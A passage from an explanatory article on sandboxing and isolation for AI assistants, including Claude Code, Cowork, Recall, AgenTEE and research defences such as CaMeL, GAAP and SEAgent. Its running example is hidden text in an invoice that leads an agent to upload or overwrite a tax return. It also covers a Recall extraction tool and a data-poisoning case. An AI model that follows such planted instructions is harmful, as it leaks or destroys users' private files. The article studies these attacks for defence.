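Cowork's network rules don't cover web search, the web fetch tool or connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. The fetch tool can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which makes it harder for an injection to hide stolen text in a made-up web address. A connector that can send email has no equivalent limit on what the message contains.

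Across Anthropic's products, the virtual machine software and the operating systems' own isolation features held up, while the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic's lesson is to look for flaws in newer, custom-built components, because older ones have had years of attacks to expose their mistakes.

### Cowork moves to the cloud

In July 2026, researchers reported that a local Cowork session could reach files on a Mac outside the connected folder. Kurfürst (2026), in *Nejen modely OpenAI se utrhly ze řetězu*, writes that Anthropic closed their report as "informative" without a direct fix. However, Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, describes the issue as partially mitigated.

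Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. On 6 October 2026, Pro, Max and Ultra users lost the option to run new tasks locally, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks they had already started on their computers can finish there, and some business customers still have local sessions.

In a cloud session, both the agent loop and the code run on Anthropic's servers, in an environment that Anthropic creates for that session and destroys afterwards. The environment can't reach Alice's home network. All its traffic passes through a proxy, which code in the environment can't reconfigure because the proxy runs outside it. This is more secure than running the proxy inside the virtual machine.

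Alice's folders stay on her computer, and the Claude desktop app brokers access to them. When a task requires the invoice, the app checks that it is in a folder she has connected and sends a copy of only that file. The agent can also write to connected folders, within the permissions she has set. If she closes the app, the session loses access to her files but continues the rest of its work.

This arrangement keeps hostile code away from her computer, but it sends the files the agent uses to Anthropic's servers. It also doesn't stop a prompt injection from making the agent request another file in the same folder from the app.

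Anthropic directs users to Claude Code in the desktop app if they want new tasks to stay on their own computers. This conflicts somewhat with its advice to choose a barrier based on how well the user can supervise the agent. Someone who chose Cowork because she can't read shell commands may end up with a tool whose command sandbox is off until she turns it on in the settings. With Claude Code, the files Claude reads would still go to the model's provider.

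### Running the invoice test

In this example, Alice keeps the invoice in a folder called Paperwork and her tax return in Documents. She starts Claude Code in Paperwork, first with the sandbox off and then with it on. Sandboxed commands run without prompts, and she hasn't allowed any network hosts. In Cowork, she starts a cloud session and connects only Paperwork, with write permission. She hasn't added any connectors or allowed Claude to use her browser or other apps.

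| | Claude Code, sandbox off | Claude Code, sandbox on | Cowork in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What else can it read?** | Nearly everything Alice's account can read | Nearly everything, by default | Other files in Paperwork |
| **What can it change?** | Nearly everything Alice's account can change, if she approves | Files in Paperwork; others only with approval | Files in Paperwork |
| **What can it send?** | Anything it can read, if she approves | Anything it can read, to hosts she allows | Anything in Paperwork, if the network rules leave a route |
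| **Who decides?** | Alice, at each prompt | The sandbox for most commands, Alice for exceptions | Alice, by connecting the folder, then by her approval setting |

When Alice asks Claude Code for the total with the sandbox off, the hidden text can make the model propose a command that reads the tax return and uploads it. Her only protections are Claude Code's permission prompt and possibly a macOS prompt for access to the Documents folder, which won't appear if Terminal already has access.

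With the sandbox on, a command can read the tax return without her approval. The proxy then stops the upload because the stranger's address isn't on the allowlist, and she sees a prompt about an unfamiliar host. She only wanted a total, so the prompt gives her a good reason to refuse. In strict mode, the proxy blocks the upload without prompting her. The sandboxed command can't overwrite the return either, because Documents is outside the writable folders, although Claude may ask to retry the command outside the sandbox.

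Cowork is better at limiting access to a single file. Alice can attach the invoice to a task without connecting any folder. The agent then has only a copy, so it can't open the tax return or damage the original invoice. Even if she connects Paperwork, the agent can't open the return in Documents.

In the second variant, Alice asks for help with her paperwork and doesn't name a file. Claude Code and Cowork can both find the invoice in Paperwork. Cowork still can't open Documents, but if she keeps the tax return in Paperwork as well, the agent can fetch a copy of it and overwrite the original. It can send the copy to the stranger if the network rules allow a suitable address, or if she later adds an email connector. If she makes the folder read-only, the agent can't overwrite the original, but it can still fetch a copy and send it under the same conditions.

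Anthropic advises users not to give Cowork sensitive files such as financial documents, and to create a separate working folder for it. Withholding financial documents is hard when the task is about an invoice, but using a separate folder is more practical. Alice can connect a folder that holds only the invoices she wants Claude to read, and keep the tax return elsewhere.

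## Isolating the model and its stored data: Private Compute Core, Recall and AgenTEE

Folder limits and command sandboxes protect Alice's files from an assistant. Other designs protect the model, or the personal data it draws on, from other programs by putting it in an isolated component. Both approaches use sandboxes and virtual machines. An isolated component may stop a malicious app from reading Alice's conversation with her assistant about the invoice, but it doesn't protect against the invoice's hidden text, because Alice gave the invoice to the model herself.

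Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that running a model on the device determines where the computation happens, but not which data an assistant may combine or what it may do with the result. They audited the public documentation for Apple's on-device Foundation Models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's AICore and Microsoft's Recall. On a scale from 0 to 3, all four scored 1 for limiting the data they use. The documentation left too much unspecified to score their control over tool calls and data sent elsewhere. Chung and Badhe both work at Google. They did not test any of the products, so the scores reflect what the companies have documented, not how well the components resist attacks.

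### Private Compute Core

Some Android features need to observe nearly everything on the phone. Live Caption subtitles any audio that is playing, Now Playing recognises music in the room, and Smart Reply suggests replies to the conversation on screen. Google runs them in Private Compute Core, an isolated environment introduced with Android 12. Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Private Compute Core Architecture*.

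On Pixel phones, these features belong to a Google package called Android System Intelligence. In 2022 it had permission to access text messages, contacts, the call log, the microphone and the camera, and it could also receive screen content and notifications. With an internet connection, it could upload almost anything about Alice. Since Android 12, features in Private Compute Core have had no permission to use the internet. Marchiori and colleagues consider the wide access safe because the system limits what data can leave. Of Willison's three conditions for data theft, Google allows access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, but restricts the outbound channel.

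The features still need new models, and Google wants to learn from how people use them. A separate app, Private Compute Services, carries this traffic. It offers three kinds of operation:

- **Downloads:** it fetches models that are the same for every user.
- **Private lookups:** it retrieves an item from an online database, using encryption that hides from the server which item the phone requested.
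- **Combined statistics and training:** each phone runs a computation on its own data and returns only the result. A cryptographic protocol lets the server see totals over many phones but no individual result.

Private Compute Services is a broker that, like the monitor in OpenSSH, accepts only a short list of requests. None of the three operations lets a feature send an arbitrary message to an arbitrary address. Google publishes the app's code so that outsiders can check what it sends. The features can be closed source, so outsiders can see less of what happens to the data before it reaches the app.

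Android also limits which programs on the phone can connect to these features. Those allowed to connect to Android System Intelligence include Private Compute Services, part of Android's user interface, and the system components for contacts, media and telephony. Other apps must use Android's public APIs, where the system can control what they receive.

Smart Reply's suggestions appear in the keyboard, but they could reveal Alice's conversation to the keyboard's maker. The feature therefore draws the suggestions itself, in an area whose contents the keyboard can't read. The text leaves Private Compute Core only when Alice taps a suggestion. Google also found that the keyboard could guess the words by trying different letters and tracking how many suggestions were showing. To prevent this, Smart Reply stops narrowing its suggestions after several keystrokes.

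### AICore and Gemini Nano

AICore is the Android system service that runs Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for phones. Apps can share one copy of the model instead of each supplying its own, but sharing could expose one app's prompts to another. According to *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024), AICore handles each request separately, processes requests from one app at a time, and keeps no record of the input or output afterwards.

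AICore follows the rules of Private Compute Core. It has no direct internet access, downloads models through Private Compute Services, and can interact with only a few system packages. Google can change the list of those packages only through a full Android update.

Suppose Alice's assistant uses Gemini Nano to read the invoice:

1. Alice picks the PDF, and the assistant extracts its text.
2. The assistant sends the text and her question to AICore.
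3. Gemini Nano generates a response, and safety filters check both the input and the output.
4. AICore returns the response to the assistant and keeps no record of the request.
5. The assistant displays the response. If the response is a request to use a tool, the assistant may run the tool.

AICore protects the invoice from other apps between steps 2 and 4. The theft would happen in step 5, when the assistant uses its own file grants and internet connection. Zhang and Couque present the filters as a safeguard against unsafe content and do not claim that the filters catch planted instructions.

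The promise not to keep records likewise covers only AICore's own processing, as a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026) points out. The assistant can still store the invoice's text or upload it to a server, even though the model stays on the phone.

This design can offer more protection when Google also isolates the code that calls the model. Zhang and Couque describe a reply feature like Smart Reply, in which sandboxed code reads the conversation and calls Gemini Nano for the keyboard. An ordinary assistant lacks this separation because the same app reads a document, such as an invoice, and acts on the model's answer.

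### Protected virtual machines

An attacker who takes over the kernel can get past Android's app sandboxes. Protected KVM (pKVM) is meant to keep some data safe even then. KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and normally the kernel can read their memory. With pKVM, a small hypervisor beneath the kernel assigns memory to a protected virtual machine and blocks the kernel from accessing it.

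Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenTEE* that these virtual machines are shielded from the Android kernel but rely on the hypervisor for their security. An attacker who compromised the hypervisor could read the data inside them.

Google says Private Compute Core and pKVM are among the technologies that protect data for features such as Magic Cue, which runs in the background and offers suggestions unprompted. Google doesn't explain which parts of Magic Cue run in a virtual machine. A virtual machine wouldn't stop prompt injection, because a model inside it would still process the hidden text in the same way.

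### Recall, before and after the redesign

Recall is an optional Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text in it, and lets the user search for things she has seen. It runs on Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor for AI tasks. Recall works across applications, so it can weaken the protection a file had in its original place. If Alice opens her tax return from a USB stick and then unplugs the stick, Recall may still have screenshots of the return.

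Microsoft's first version of Recall, in 2024, stored this history in an unencrypted database. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the contents, and GeekWire quotes his description: "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed". Microsoft delayed the release. Engadget reports that in June 2024 the company announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, would encrypt the database, and would require Windows Hello, which signs users in with a face or fingerprint.

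Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that the redesigned Recall encrypts each screenshot with its own key. The keys depend on the computer's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects cryptographic keys, and on the user's Windows Hello identity. Only code in an enclave, a protected region of memory, can use them. The Windows hypervisor isolates this enclave from the kernel and from administrators.

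When Alice searches Recall, the process is as follows:

1. She signs in with Windows Hello.
2. Code in the enclave decrypts the data it needs and runs the search.
3. The enclave releases the results to a protected Windows process, which passes them on for display.
4. A program outside the enclave shows her the results. Microsoft classes this program as untrusted.
5. Her authorisation expires after a time, and she has to sign in again.

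Microsoft's Recall has an on-device filter, on by default, that is meant to reduce the number of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers it stores. An income figure from a tax return is none of these, so Alice shouldn't count on the filter to leave it out.

Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025. GeekWire reports that the University of Pennsylvania's information security office still judged the available version an unacceptable risk that month and urged the university's administrators to disable it.

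### A finding against the current version

In 2026, Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, it targets AIXHost.exe, the process that displays Recall's timeline. This process has no AppContainer, and Windows doesn't stop another program running under the same account from injecting code into it. Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid" and found no fault with the encryption.

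The tool waits until Alice signs in to Recall. The inserted code then requests her history through Recall's normal interfaces, after the enclave has decrypted it. This needs no administrator rights. Hagenah also reported that he could delete Recall's data from a standard account without signing in, and extract screenshots and some metadata without Windows Hello.

Microsoft closed his report on 3 April, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design. Mynavi News' *Windows 11「Recall」に新たな脆弱性か 記録データを抽出可能、研究者が指摘* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, explains the reasoning, which is that malware in Alice's session doesn't need Recall because it can already take its own screenshots. Mynavi News accepts part of this but doesn't think it justifies leaving the stored history exposed.

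The objection is sound. Malware that arrives today can capture what Alice opens from now on, but Recall may still hold the tax return she read two months ago. Microsoft had also promised more than the usual separation between accounts. In 2024 it described the expiring authorisation as a restriction on malware that tries to "ride along" with a sign-in, which is what Hagenah's tool does.

If the hidden text in the invoice made an ordinary desktop agent download and run a tool like Hagenah's, the tool would run under Alice's account, as his attack requires. Alice's snapshots would be harder to reach from an agent with its own Windows account, because Recall doesn't share snapshots between users.

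TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reports that Microsoft is testing a more limited feature called Context Vault. Users would add items by hand and could give AI products from other companies access to them. This is closer to a file picker than to continuous capture, but each item would remain available after the task the user added it for.

### AgenTEE: separate machines for the agent, the model and the apps

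A trusted execution environment is a protected area for code and data that the rest of the device, including its operating system, can't read. Phones have long had one, Arm TrustZone, which handles small jobs such as checking a fingerprint or protecting films against copying. It is poorly suited to running a language model because its memory is limited and outside developers have restricted access to it.

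AgenTEE, a research design from Imperial College London, instead uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which adds protected virtual machines called realms. The device's hypervisor still gives each realm memory and processor time, but the hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading the realm's contents. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor checks the hypervisor's requests. This leaves less code to trust, because the monitor has about 27,000 lines and the hypervisor has about 300,000.

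Abdollahi and colleagues put three kinds of component in separate realms:

- the agent's own program, which builds the prompts and chooses tools;
- the inference engine, which runs the model and holds its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its working memory of the conversation;
- apps from other companies that the agent can call.

Each realm starts with publicly available software that contains no secrets. It connects to the company that owns the component and sends a signed record of the software it is running, a step called attestation. If the record is correct, the company sends the model, the prompts or the private code. The realms verify one another before they exchange data through shared memory that the operating system can't read. An ordinary app outside the realms takes Alice's question and shows her the answer.

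The design is mainly for the companies that make the model, the agent and the apps. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that these companies distrust one another and the operating system on Alice's device. The attacker wants their model weights, code or passwords. Everyone trusts the Arm hardware and firmware, and Alice trusts her own operating system. The design doesn't cover physical attacks or attempts to infer secrets from effects such as timing.

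Abdollahi and colleagues argue that keeping an agent's prompts secret also helps against prompt injection, because an attacker who has read them can write a more effective injection. The benefit is modest because the attacker can still try general instructions that don't depend on the prompts. Attestation doesn't help against prompt injection, since it can prove that a genuine agent is calling a genuine mail app but not that Alice wanted the message sent.

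No commercial hardware supported the architecture at the time, so the researchers tested a prototype on a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive single-board computer. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models, and compared AgenTEE with two weaker arrangements, ordinary processes and ordinary virtual machines. Based on the median of nine queries, AgenTEE added less than 5.15 per cent to the response time compared with the processes, and less than 2.53 per cent compared with the virtual machines.

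The absolute times were long. With the larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, the chatbot took about 278 seconds per answer as an ordinary process and 290 seconds in AgenTEE. A modern phone should be much faster, especially once realms can use graphics or AI processors, but the relative slowdown might then change. The tests measured only the exchange between agent and model, not the time that calls to other companies' apps would add.

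### Running the invoice test

In this example, the assistant already has permission to open the tax return and a tool for sending messages. The table shows how well each design protects against three attackers.

| | Another app | A compromised operating system | Hidden text in the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private Compute Core** | Blocks direct access to the features' data | No protection if the kernel is compromised | Leaves no general way to upload data |
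| **AICore** | Keeps one app's requests from another | No protection if the kernel is compromised | Does not limit the assistant's tools |
| **Protected virtual machine (pKVM)** | Protects memory inside the machine | Protects that memory unless the hypervisor is compromised too | Does not limit the assistant's tools |
| **Recall** | Blocks other accounts; a program under Alice's account can extract data after she signs in | Protects the keys and the data inside the enclave, but not results it has released | Does not stop an agent under Alice's account from running an extraction tool |
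| **AgenTEE** | Protects everything inside the realms | Protects the realms, but not Alice's question or the answer on her screen | Does not limit the assistant's tools |

Suppose a malicious game on Alice's phone tries to read her conversation about the invoice. AICore doesn't give the game the prompt or the response, and Android keeps the game out of the assistant's private directory. The game would need another way to read the conversation, such as permission to read the screen.

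If the attacker controls the operating system, the model may be safe while Alice's documents are not. AgenTEE prevents the attacker from reading the model's working memory, but the invoice has to pass through the ordinary part of the phone to reach the agent, and the tax return is stored there. The attacker can therefore copy both without accessing a realm.

Isolation doesn't stop the hidden text, which needs no access to the protected component's memory. With AICore, Gemini Nano can output a request to send the tax return, and the assistant carries it out. With AgenTEE, the agent can pass the tax return to a mail app in another realm. As with Cowork's virtual machine, ordinary security software can't inspect activity inside the isolated environment, so the isolation could make this theft harder to detect.

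Private Compute Core does better against the hidden text because Google limits what its features can do as well as who can reach them. If a stranger's message distorted Smart Reply's suggestions, the feature might offer Alice a bad answer, such as one that agrees to a payment, but she would still have to tap it. Smart Reply has no tool that could fetch her tax return and upload it. A general assistant needs more freedom to be useful, so Google can't move one into Private Compute Core and keep the same protection.

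None of these designs controls which documents the assistant may search when Alice asks for help with her paperwork without choosing a file. That still depends on storage permissions, folder grants and access lists. On a PC with Recall, text from the invoice may also remain in the history after she deletes the PDF. The attacker's instructions probably wouldn't be legible in a screenshot if they were written in white on a white page, but they could be if they were in small print. An agent that later searched the history might then read them.

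## Research designs that track where text came from

An operating system treats the assistant as one program, so it can't distinguish a file request made to answer Alice's question from one prompted by hidden text in the invoice. Several research groups have therefore tried to split the assistant into parts, or to record outside the model where each piece of text came from and where it may go.

Many of these designs use information flow control, which attaches labels such as "from a stranger" or "private" to data and copies each label to anything computed from it. These labels are meant to follow the invoice's text into a summary, an email or a payment, whereas the provenance marks on Android, macOS and Windows stay with the file.

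In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs affect which outputs. With a language model, a cautious designer has to assume that everything the model has read influences everything it writes next. One sentence from a stranger would then make the whole conversation untrusted, unless the designer keeps that sentence away from the model that holds the privileges.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues split the assistant into two parts. The trusted part has the assistant's full authority but reads only the user's request and material from sources trusted under the policy. The restricted part reads everything else and has no tools by default.

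Suppose the assistant can open all of Alice's files and send email, and she asks for the total on the invoice:

1. The trusted part reads her question and calls the tool that opens the invoice.
2. Prompt Flow Integrity stores the invoice's text in a table outside the model. The trusted part receives only a placeholder, such as #DATA0.
3. The trusted part sends the restricted part a query. It contains the placeholder and the form of the answer, in this case a single item called "total".
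4. A fresh copy of the restricted part reads the whole invoice, including the hidden instructions. Even if it obeys them, it has no tool for opening the tax return or sending anything.
5. The restricted part returns an answer. The system stores the answer as #DATA1 and again passes on only the placeholder.
6. The trusted part writes "The total is #DATA1". Before filling in the placeholder, the system shows Alice the value and its source, and asks whether to continue.

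The hidden text never reaches the component that could leak the return. As in OpenSSH, the component that handles untrusted input has few privileges, and here it can only answer a question.

The check in step 6 follows from the general rule that the system alerts the user whenever untrusted data enters an operation that the restricted part could not perform itself. Answering Alice counts as such an operation because a false total or a phishing link could mislead her. She can tell the system to trust a source once, always or never, and developers can mark sources as trusted in advance, so the alert doesn't have to appear every time.

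The same rule covers an attack that contains no command. If Alice asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the trusted part puts a placeholder for the account number into the payment. The alert then shows the number, the invoice it came from and the payment it would go into. She may then notice a false number, but only if she knows the right one.

Sometimes the trusted part has to read the text itself, for example when Alice asks the assistant to follow the steps in a letter. The trusted part then requests an answer of a special type, "prompt", and the system shows Alice an alert asking whether she fully trusts the text. If she agrees, the text enters the trusted part, which has all the assistant's authority. The alert displays the text, so Alice could see an instruction hidden in the letter as white text on a white background if she read far enough.

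### Fixing the plan first: CaMeL and ACE

Prompt Flow Integrity lets the trusted part choose each step during the task. CaMeL fixes the steps before the assistant reads any outside text. A model that receives only the user's request writes a short program, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the text the program retrieves. For the invoice, the program would open the file, have the second model extract the total, and display it. The hidden text can still falsify the total, but it can't add a step that sends the tax return.

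An attacker can still change the values that a fixed plan uses. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text to the message that claimed a different ID, so the agent gave the attacker access. This is the data poisoning that Apple describes for Siri AI.

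CaMeL also uses a policy to check where data goes, as Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. A rule against using IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's legitimate request.

In CaMeL, the planner has to know which tools exist. If an outside developer wrote a tool's description, that description may itself contain instructions. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, deal with this by planning in three stages:

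1. A model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. It uses generic steps such as "read file" and "send email", without seeing any installed app.
2. The system matches each step to an installed app and checks the result against rules on where information may flow.
3. It runs the plan, with barriers between the apps.

A malicious app can still describe itself as a file reader, and the system might choose it for that step. But its description can't add an email to the plan, and the rules can prevent private data from reaching the app.

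### SEAgent: labels on tools

SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues, lets the model plan freely but constrains it with mandatory rules, much as SELinux constrains Android apps. It gives every tool five labels. Three describe the kind of thing the tool acts on, the type of action, and how much harm the action could cause. The other two describe whether anyone has vetted the content the tool returns and whether that content is personal.

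Under this scheme, the labels for Alice's assistant might be:

| Tool | Acts on | Action | Sensitivity | Integrity of result | Privacy of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open message attachment** | External | Read | Low | Unfiltered | General |
| **Find tax document** | Local | Read | High | Trusted | Personal |
| **Send email** | External | Write | High | Trusted | General |
| **Overwrite file** | Local | Write | High | Trusted | General |

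During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of the information flows between the user, the assistant and the tools. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its policies. One policy blocks any path from an external, unfiltered source to a write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool.

The hidden text in the invoice leads the assistant to open the attachment, find the tax document and send an email. SEAgent allows the search because it only reads data, then blocks the email under both policies. It would also block an attempt to overwrite the tax document. Its decisions don't depend on the model's reasoning, so making the hidden text more persuasive doesn't help the attacker.

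The same policy also blocks Alice if she asks the assistant to open the invoice and email it to her accountant. Whoever sets up the system can change "deny" to "ask", or add an exception for certain addresses. SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, whereas the OpenSSH monitor would refuse it.

SEAgent also addresses the delayed attack that Apple illustrates with a timer label. It clears the assistant's context after each task but keeps a dictionary of past requests and tool results, each tagged with its origin. When a later task needs an old entry, SEAgent restores both the entry's text and its place in the graph. An instruction that arrived with the invoice on Monday would therefore still count as unfiltered on Friday.

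### GAAP: permission for each item and recipient

Stanley and colleagues don't trust the model at all, even before it reads a stranger's text. Their system, GAAP, assumes that an attacker may control the model's output and some of the services it contacts. It protects the user's private data with three records that the model cannot edit:

- **A private data store** holds items such as a date of birth or a passport number. The model sees the names of the items but not their values.
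- **A permission store** records which item may go to which outside party.
- **A disclosure log** records what has already gone where.

GAAP requires the model to write a program for each task, then analyses the program to find out which private data could reach each outside call. It treats files and other tool results as private by default. If it has no stored decision about sending a particular item to a particular party, it asks the user and stores the answer.

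GAAP also treats the company that provides the model as an outside party. When Alice asks for the total, GAAP first checks whether she allows that company to receive the invoice. Suppose she does, and the hidden text makes the model write a second program that emails her tax return to a stranger. GAAP traces the return's contents to the email call, finds no permission for that recipient, and prompts her for a decision.

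GAAP uses the log to track private data that may come back from places it was sent. Suppose Alice once allowed the assistant to upload her tax return to her accountant's website. When a later task downloads something from that site, GAAP treats the download as possibly containing the tax return and checks again before sending it anywhere else.

GAAP's permissions can be more precise than the list of permitted addresses that failed in Claude Cowork. For email, GAAP can identify the recipient's address, not just the mail service. To do this, it relies on short descriptions of each tool, called annotations, which it assumes are correct. Without them, it might have to ask Alice whether to share all her files with everyone she can email, which she couldn't sensibly answer.

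GAAP does not protect files from damage. If the hidden text makes the model replace the tax return with a blank page, no private data leaves, so GAAP does not intervene.

### CSAgent: rules that depend on the request

Deleting a file may be what Alice wants or a serious mistake, depending on what she asked for. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system with different rules for different purposes. It is designed for computer-use agents, which operate a device through functions, typed commands or the screen.

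For each function that could cause harm, an app's developer lists the likely reasons for using it and the conditions that apply to each reason. For example, if a user asks to remove a particular file, the request has to name it. If the user asks to clean up temporary files, the files have to be old and in a temporary folder. If the user asks to send an email, the request has to specify the recipient.

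When Alice makes a request, a separate language model reads it and chooses the matching purposes from the developer's list. This model doesn't read the invoice, so the hidden text can't change its choice. A service in the operating system then checks the conditions before each action. If she has asked only for a total, no purpose for sending email should match, and the service can ask her or tell the agent to try something else.

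### What the tests found

Most of these groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant working with email, banking, travel bookings and Slack, a workplace messaging service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in tool results. Researchers measure how many tasks the assistant completes and how many attacks succeed.

The groups used different models and sometimes changed the tasks, so the table is better for judging each design's effect than for ranking the designs. The figures come from AgentDojo unless the table lists another test.

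| Design | Attack success without and with the design | Tasks completed without and with it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt Flow Integrity, with GPT-4o** | 81.4% and 0% | 81.4% and 61.9% | 63% more time, 88% more money |
| **SEAgent** | 39.1% and 0% | 73.0% and 68.3% on API-Bank | About a third more tokens and 1 to 4 seconds per task on API-Bank |
| **GAAP, with GPT-5** | 75% to 100% and 0%, on its own tests | 80.1% and 64.6% | 13% more time but 22% less money, on its own tests |
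| **CSAgent, with DeepSeek-V3** | 47.2% and 2.0% | 53.8% and 35.5%, while under attack | 48% more time, 34% more tokens |

In giving Prompt Flow Integrity a zero, Kim and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the system alerts the user, since she may refuse. By that measure, an assistant that asks about every tool call also scores zero. Prompt Flow Integrity's advantage is that it asks less often, about 1.5 times per AgentDojo task instead of 4.1. Its protection still depends heavily on the user, who may approve without reading.

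Kim and colleagues also built a test modelled on Android's shared storage, with one folder open to every app and one private folder. The assistant can read both. The attacker controls an ordinary app and plants text in the shared folder, including in file names. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. Prompt Flow Integrity again reduced this to zero, but the average task took about three times as long. The test had only 19 tasks, and the researchers wrote 14 of them.

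All four models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones resist planted instructions much better. That resistance may not extend to false information, though. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, planted commands affected 12 per cent of tasks and planted data affected 38 per cent. The comparison is rough because the researchers often counted a data attack as successful if the attacker's data simply ended up in a privileged operation.

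Newer models might also complete more tasks under Prompt Flow Integrity. In about three quarters of the tasks that failed only with the defence on, the model had misused a placeholder or written a poor query. Kim and colleagues suggest training models to handle placeholders. This seems promising because the security doesn't depend on the training.

Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both of which plant instructions in tool results, to test SEAgent against attacks, but measured its usefulness on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-use tasks. On a version of API-Bank that condenses each conversation into one request, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the assistant had consulted Wikipedia. This is weak evidence of how often SEAgent would wrongly block an assistant whose job is to act on messages and invoices.

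Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with 20 tasks and three injections. The most revealing injection made the agent send the user's social security number wherever it should have sent a phone number. A language model that judged each call allowed this every time, as did Conseca, which generates a policy for each task, because the number looked harmless in an email. GAAP blocked the disclosure because it tracked where the number came from, regardless of how it looked.

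On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 64.6 per cent of tasks with one attempt at writing its program, the same as GAAP, and 71.0 per cent with up to ten attempts. Li and colleagues report that ACE stopped every attack in two injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. It completed more than 80 per cent of the tasks in a LangChain tool-use suite, which is probably an easier test than AgentDojo.

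Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent stops 99.36 per cent of attacks, a geometric mean over three benchmarks. The simple average is 98.9 per cent. For typed commands and screen control, they paired user requests with actions that didn't fit them and tested whether CSAgent would reject the actions. This tests the policies but not how an agent behaves when it reads a hostile screen. They attribute the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo to manipulation of the content of answers, which they consider outside the system's scope.

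### When the file should decide the next step

These designs work best when Alice's request contains the whole plan, but with real paperwork it often can't. For example, the form she needs to fill in may be named only in a letter from the tax office, and she may reasonably ask her assistant to follow the letter's instructions.

In one of GAAP's test tasks, the user asks the agent to complete a task written in a file. CaMeL can't do this because it has to write its program before reading the file. GAAP checks whether the file may go to the model's provider, then lets the model read it and write a new program. Prompt Flow Integrity instead checks whether the user trusts the text as an instruction.

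Both approaches let the assistant finish the task, but they protect Alice differently once she agrees. With Prompt Flow Integrity, any hidden instruction in the approved text has the assistant's full authority. GAAP asks Alice again before the instruction can send the tax return to a new recipient, but it doesn't stop the instruction from damaging files. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects the plan.

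Gong and colleagues ran into the same problem on AgentDojo, where many tasks depend on information from the web or email. CSAgent blocked actions based on that information, which they call reasonable because a deployed version would ask the user. They also ended each task at the first block, so a system that let the user approve the action and continue might complete more tasks than they report.

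An assistant can process many invoices with less freedom than the task seems to require. To include the supplier's reference number in a payment, for example, it has to copy a value from the invoice, which it can do with a placeholder, but it doesn't have to let the invoice's text determine which tool it calls next.

### A stranger's file in a trusted place

Labels help only if they are assigned correctly, and the rules in these experiments would often mislabel the invoice. Gong and colleagues treated local files and calendars as trusted, and the web and email as untrusted. Kim and colleagues trusted files in private folders. Under either rule, an invoice written by a stranger could count as trusted if it arrives in a messaging app and ends up in Alice's Documents folder.

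SEAgent has a related problem because it assigns labels to tools. If the assistant reads every local file with one tool, the invoice and the tax return get the same labels. If that tool is labelled "local", the policy against external text doesn't apply to the invoice. The policy on emailing sensitive personal data might still stop the assistant from emailing the return, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from following the invoice's hidden text and overwriting the return.

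Developers could reduce these errors by reading the operating system's provenance mark when the assistant opens a file. They could also write SEAgent rules that depend on a tool's inputs, such as the folder a file is in. Neither would eliminate the errors, since marks can disappear and people move files.

Cautious rules can also block legitimate tasks. In the API-Bank tests, the two tasks that SEAgent wrongly blocked involved recording health data and booking an appointment after consulting Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would avoid this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would also give attackers a way in. The researchers defend fixed labels as predictable and easy to audit, and suggest that future versions could update labels while the agent runs.

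### Who writes the policies

Kim and colleagues examined 75 tools by hand to set the policies for their tests. They propose that tool developers set these policies in future and that an app store review them. Developers will declare what an app needs when the platform requires it, as they do on Android. Few traditional Windows programs use AppContainer, which is optional for them, and this suggests that most developers won't do the work unless they have to.

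Language models can help write labels and policies. Ji and colleagues had a model propose labels and a person check them. Gong and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 generate CSAgent's policies, about 150 per app in the phone tests. They generate policies in advance because a model asked several times to write rules for the same function gives noticeably different ones. Generating them in advance also lets a developer correct a bad rule once for all users.

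Gaps in the first set of generated policies let some test attacks through. After one round of revision, CSAgent stopped all the attacks on typed commands and screen control. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how the revised policies would handle new attacks.

GAAP avoids much of the advance work by prompting the user for decisions. Over its 20 test tasks, it interrupted the user 39 times, or 58 times if it did not keep answers from one task to the next. Prompts should become less frequent as the user returns to the same services. But in the early weeks, the user could get into the habit of approving prompts without reading them, and GAAP would then store any mistakes as permissions.

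### Assistants that tap and scroll

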